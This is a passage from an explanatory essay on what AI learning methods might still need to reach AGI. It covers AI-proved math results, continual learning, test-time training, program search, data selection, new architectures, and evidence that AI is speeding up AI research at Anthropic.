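These results refute the idea that models can solve only problems whose solutions are in their training data, or close variants of those problems. Mathematics still isn't solved in Ruthenis's sense, since P versus NP and several other famous problems remain open.

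Another result from October is an especially clear example. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refutes two standard conjectures in computer science. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. One conjecture held that checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes essentially n² steps, but the new method takes about n^1.9992. Many papers had used the conjecture as a working assumption, so the model couldn't have learned the answer from them.

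The results also support the reply that more data and computation can make up for inefficient learning, at least in mathematics. A model trained on far more text than any mathematician has read can now prove things that no mathematician had managed to prove. However, mathematics suits this approach unusually well because developers can produce many practice problems, and a proof checker can reject a wrong answer without an experiment. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about medicine or management, where examples are scarcer and mistakes can take years to show up.

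A list of solved problems is less useful for judging whether models can create important new concepts. People had already posed these problems in terms of existing concepts, and a long search through combinations of known methods can sometimes solve a hard problem. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a *Quanta Magazine* article from November 2026, describes a possible example. AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

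Other problems have required new ideas. Around 1830 Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group to find out which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula that uses roots. Mathematicians and physicists later used groups for problems that had nothing to do with polynomials. The AI-written proofs may contain ideas of similar value. Mathematicians can find out by trying those ideas on other problems, but that could take a while. Galois's main paper wasn't published until 1846, fourteen years after his death.

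Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing whether a model can reinvent an old concept that it has never seen. Benson-Tilman would count such a reinvention as evidence, and gives Georg Cantor's diagonal argument as an example. Cantor published it in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A developer could train a model only on text from before that year and see whether it comes up with the argument. If it did, that would be strong evidence that language models can create concepts. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1891 than today's models need.

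## What would have to change for these systems to approach AGI?

One answer is that existing methods will be enough, given more computation, data and reinforcement learning. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, takes this view in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He also expected pretraining to hit diminishing returns in 2025, so he evidently doesn't think a slowdown in one stage of training rules out AGI.

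Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that models may not need to learn on the job as people do, because training on a wide enough range of tasks, together with a long prompt, might cover most of what a job requires. A prompt of a million tokens holds about 770,000 words, roughly as many as a child hears in one to two months. That is a reasonable amount of material for starting a new job, but much less than people pick up over years of working in it.

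Microsoft AI (2026) took much the same approach with MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that is competitive with others of its size in science and coding. The company describes its pretraining as "a simple scaling approach" and did not train the model to imitate a stronger one. It designed its reinforcement learning so that scores would keep rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, which means that each gain of the same size takes more steps than the last.

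The best evidence for this view comes from 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell quickly and models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to playing most of its games well. Raschka expects companies to keep investing in pretraining, with some gains coming from mundane decisions such as how much code to include. But as Byrnes argues, a rising score can't show that a model will acquire abilities the test leaves out. The view is also hard to refute if its supporters count every new method as a continuation of earlier ones. Training models to reason at length was a new idea in 2024, and people now list it among the things that only need scaling up.

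### Sutskever's case

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks models lack something basic. In November 2025 he told Patel that they are dramatically worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to situations unlike their training examples.

Sutskever compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Models resemble the first student because companies collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He thinks this helps explain why models that do well on tests can still make strange mistakes at work. For example, a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when someone points out the second.

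Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and walking, since their ancestors did both for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general way of learning. This doesn't quite follow, because a person learning to program can reuse older skills, such as language and planning.

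One possible ingredient Sutskever discussed is a value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a queen for nothing knows the move was bad before the game ends. A reliable value function would give reinforcement learning far more information than a single pass or fail. Sutskever said he had ideas about what makes human learning so reliable but couldn't discuss them, and he expected that a system that learns like a person would take 5 to 20 years to develop.

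GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games, less than a year later, suggests that generalisation can improve greatly without a publicly known change in how models learn. The evidence is inconclusive, because the first student would also do well in a new contest after enough practice at similar ones. A better test would be a job that no company had prepared the model to do.

### Learning after release

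Most language models stop learning when their developer releases them. What a model works out in one conversation does not carry over to the next unless software saves notes and puts them back into the prompt. Continual learning would let the model's weights keep changing after release.

Simply continuing to train a model damages what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, both equal to 1, and an old skill that requires them to add up to 2. A new skill requires the first weight to be 2. Training on the new skill alone raises the first weight to 2 but leaves the second at 1, because the new skill doesn't depend on it. The sum becomes 3 and the old skill is lost, even though weights of 2 and 0 would work for both skills.

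Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of the damage, but developers then have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues tried a more selective method. Their model had a large table of memory slots and used only a few of them for each token. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. Teaching a model new facts by adjusting all its weights lowered its score on an older set of questions by 89%. The selective method taught the facts equally well and lowered the score by 11%.

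In early 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used in-context learning to update a model's weights. They put a worked demonstration in the prompt of one copy of the model, then trained another copy to respond the same way without the demonstration. A single model trained this way learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

Both experiments were short compared with a career. If each round of learning erased 11% of a model's remaining older knowledge, less than a third would be left after ten rounds. Companies also have to make sure that a model taught by one customer doesn't reveal that customer's secrets to another. Safety tests done before release also become less informative if the model later changes.

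Large companies take continual learning seriously. Palazzolo, in *Why Some Researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Want to Change*, describes interest in it and in revising the current order of training stages. But learning on the job doesn't by itself reduce the number of examples a model needs. A model that needs 1,000 examples to learn a rule would still need 1,000 if it collected them at work.

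### Training on the task at hand

Developers can also use test-time training, which updates a model's weights for one task and discards the changes afterwards. This method was behind the best score in the 2024 ARC competition. It could help on tasks where a model would fall back on a familiar rule if it only read the examples in its prompt.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues studied the method in 2024. If a puzzle had three example pairs, their program made three practice puzzles by hiding the answer to one pair at a time. It added rotated and reflected versions, then trained a small set of extra weights on all of them. This raised accuracy up to sixfold over models without the extra training, and a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 50.5% to 57.8%. Part of the reason may be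 that extra practice is harder to create for most tasks than for grids, which can be rotated without spoiling the rule.

In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to one research problem at a time, training an open model with about 120 billion weights on its own attempts at the problem. For a few hundred dollars per problem, the model improved the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote faster code for graphics chips. A computer could score every attempt at these problems. It is unclear how far the method extends, because nobody can score a business strategy or a theory of history that quickly.

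Test-time training also keeps the weaknesses of gradient descent, so it is unlikely to find a sparse parity from a few dozen examples.

### Searching for short programs

Program search avoids gradient descent's difficulty by looking directly for a short program that fits the examples. The Occam bound implies that such a program will probably be right on new inputs too. However, the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of program length.

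A neural network can shorten the search by predicting which programs are likely. Blind search for the ten hidden positions of the 100-bit parity may have to check 17 trillion candidates. If a network's earlier training led it to give the right one a probability of 1 in 1,000, the search would need about 1,000 guesses on average. That training would supply the inductive bias, and the search would still find an exact rule that it can check.

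DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, also learned new building blocks. After solving some problems, it found pieces that its programs shared, added them to its library and used them in later searches. It learned to sort lists this way. The sorting program was so long when written with only the original commands that a blind search for it would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. Each new building block acted like a step in the staircase concepts that gradient descent learns easily.

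Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has since produced more practical results. Language models propose changes to a program, another program scores each version, and the best ones become starting points for further changes. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. It also sped up part of the code used to train Google's Gemini models, reducing their training time by 1%.

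Mike Knoop, who started ARC Prize with Chollet, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* that scale is not enough and new ideas are needed. At the time, language models were bad at the ARC puzzles, and Knoop expected an outsider to solve them. He was partly right, since many later successes combined a language model with search, but the models themselves also became much better at the puzzles.

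Program search works best for rules that can be stated exactly and checked with little computation. Nobody has written a short program that recognises sarcasm, and one may not exist. The shortest useful program for such a task could be as large as a neural network, and so too large to find by search.

### Choosing the examples

A model can learn with less computation by selecting its training examples. In 2024, Talfan Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach for models that match images with captions. For each candidate example, they compared the loss of the model in training with the loss of a reference model trained on carefully selected data. If the losses are 6 and 2, the example contains something the new model could learn. If both are 1, the model has already learned it, and if both are 10, the example is probably noise. Choosing groups of examples with a large difference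 reduced the number of training steps by a factor of up to 13 and the computation by a factor of up to 10.

Michaud's theory can be used to estimate the possible benefit. In the earlier example, a model that needed 100 exposures per concept learned 77 concepts from a million random examples and failed on 0.78% of cases. If it saw each concept exactly 100 times before moving to the next, it would learn 10,000 concepts from a million examples and fail on about 0.006% of cases. With perfect selection, error would also fall faster as data grows, because the data exponent would rise from s/(1+s) to s.

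But a developer would first have to find those examples, and at the frequencies in that calculation, the 10,000th concept appears only about once in 160 million. Finding 100 examples of it would mean searching about 16 billion. Selecting examples reduces the computation needed for training, but it can't supply text that nobody has written. To get information that isn't in the developer's collection, a model has to ask questions or run experiments, as Astra did when it tried the controls in a game.

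### New architectures and stronger biases

Building the right assumptions into a network leaves it fewer rules to choose from. CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu published in 2025, is an extreme example. The network has only about 76,000 weights, and its design treats puzzles alike if they differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a swap of colours. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, without seeing any others, by searching for a compact description of that puzzle's grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

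The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, uses the same small network to revise a draft answer repeatedly. With 7 million weights, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Repeated passes through the same layers help much less with language, where Gülbahar and colleagues gained about one point. An assumption that suits grid puzzles may help little elsewhere, as one would expect from the "no free lunch" theorems.

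Yann LeCun instead favours networks that predict a summary of what will happen next in a video, so they don't have to predict details such as the movement of every leaf. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this type from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories where it had not trained. That supports the idea that broad experience can make later learning quick. However, a million hours is about 11 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake, and moving a cup is much easier than driving.

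Knoop thinks that transformers can already represent long chains of exact reasoning and lack only a suitable learning algorithm. The parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues illustrates this well, since an 870-bit solution existed but training didn't find it. If Knoop is right, replacing or supplementing the transformer's learning algorithm is more urgent than replacing the transformer itself.

### The companies betting on another approach

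Several new companies are built around these ideas. Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea in January 2025 to combine program search with neural networks. LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to build models of the physical world. Flapping Airplanes started in January 2026 with $180 million and aims to train models on far less data. Sutskever's company has raised billions of dollars and been the most secretive of them.

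Investors think the ideas are worth trying, but their funding isn't evidence that the ideas work. A convincing result would be a model that matched a well-known one on a broad range of tasks after training on a hundredth as much text.

Magic lacked the chips to compete on size, so it worked on efficiency instead. After matching DeepSeek's pretrained model, it used ten times as much computation, at a cost of about $4 million, and achieved a lower loss than any openly available pretrained model. By Magic's own scaling laws, a model that good would otherwise have cost more than $100 million. Magic does not claim that its model needs less text, however. Computation and data are separate problems, and progress on one may not help with the other.

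### AI systems as inventors of learning methods

Someone, or possibly an AI system, has to discover a better way of learning. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that "we could conceivably see" advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He takes this possibility seriously but is not quite forecasting it.

AI systems already do a lot of work at the companies that build them. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. Tom's Hardware reports on a test in which each new Anthropic model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code as before, but that this almost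 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Faster code doesn't make a model learn from fewer examples. The leading entry in the smaller BabyLM contest, produced by an AI system called Qiushi Engine, is more relevant because it shows that AI can already find at least small improvements in data efficiency.

The most detailed look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After examining internal data for eleven weeks and interviewing about 15 employees, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

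Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause it.

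Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation that reinforcement learning reached full scale at Anthropic later than at OpenAI.

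METR also found, more importantly for the discovery of new learning methods, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". The current speed-up therefore comes mostly from helping people do research faster.

### Is computation the bottleneck?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour it would take to double the rate of progress. If half of past progress came from larger training runs and half from better methods, and the runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. If methods supplied two thirds of past progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

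Cotra then assumes that labour and computation for experiments contribute equally to new methods:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments).

If labour and computation are equally important, tripling the rate with the same computation takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report. The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour had an exponent of a quarter, tripling the rate would take 81 times the labour. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

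In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's result counts against the most extreme version of the objection, in which extra labour barely helps unless computation also grows faster. The result doesn't rule out a milder version, in which computation caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, because a doubling is too small to reveal such a cap. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, so even very clever researchers couldn't discover them with small experiments. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them.

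That second possibility is a particular problem for attempts to reduce the data models need. AI systems can run thousands of small, cheap experiments with limited text. But Kim and colleagues' fivefold data saving may not hold for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and checking would require a very expensive training run.

### Too many people working on the same idea

Research can also slow because everyone pursues the approach that already works. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an October 2026 paper by Beichen Lu and colleagues on computer science from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly papers were spread over topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every topic gets equal attention and approaches 1 when one topic gets nearly all of it. The coefficient rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Of about 919,000 moves by researchers from one subfield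 to another, 54% were into AI.

Lu and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs such as the transformer first produce many new ideas and then draw researchers away from alternatives. A new approach usually does worse at first than one that thousands of people have refined, so it struggles to attract reviewers and funding. If the missing method is very different from a transformer, these obstacles could delay it for years.

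The evidence for such a delay is indirect. The study treats nouns in abstracts as ideas, so it misses new methods described in old words. It also leaves out most unpublished work at companies, where much of the relevant research takes place. AI systems that do research could ease the problem, because cheap labour makes it easier to try unfashionable ideas. They could also make it worse, because models that learned from the same papers may propose the same experiments.

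If one-way functions exist, nobody will find an efficient learner for every simple rule, however fast research moves. AI systems can only look for methods that suit the rules people care about. The following observations would help to show which of the proposed changes those methods need.

| View | Change it thinks necessary | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods are enough, as McGrew argues | More computation, data and reinforcement learning | After several much larger training runs, models still need large amounts of expert data for each new job |
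| Generalisation is missing, as Sutskever argues | A way of learning that carries over to new situations as human learning does | A model built with 2026 methods learns an unfamiliar job from about as much instruction as a new employee |
| Models must learn after release | Weights that keep changing without losing old skills | A model with fixed weights and saved notes improves over years at a job as much as people do |
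| Models must train on the task at hand | Temporary changes to the weights for each problem | Reasoning in the prompt does equally well on new tasks for the same computation |
| Models must search for short programs, as Chollet and Knoop argue | Neural networks that guide an exact search | Networks that don't search learn new exact rules from equally few examples |
| Learners must choose their examples | Models that select data or run experiments | Chosen examples teach no more than the same number of random ones |
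| Networks need better built-in assumptions, as LeCun argues | An architecture suited to the physical world | Ordinary transformers learn to act equally well from the same video and practice |
| AI will find the missing method, as Pachocki thinks possible | Enough automated research to invent new ways of training | Automated research grows for years, but models need as much data as before to reach the same ability |
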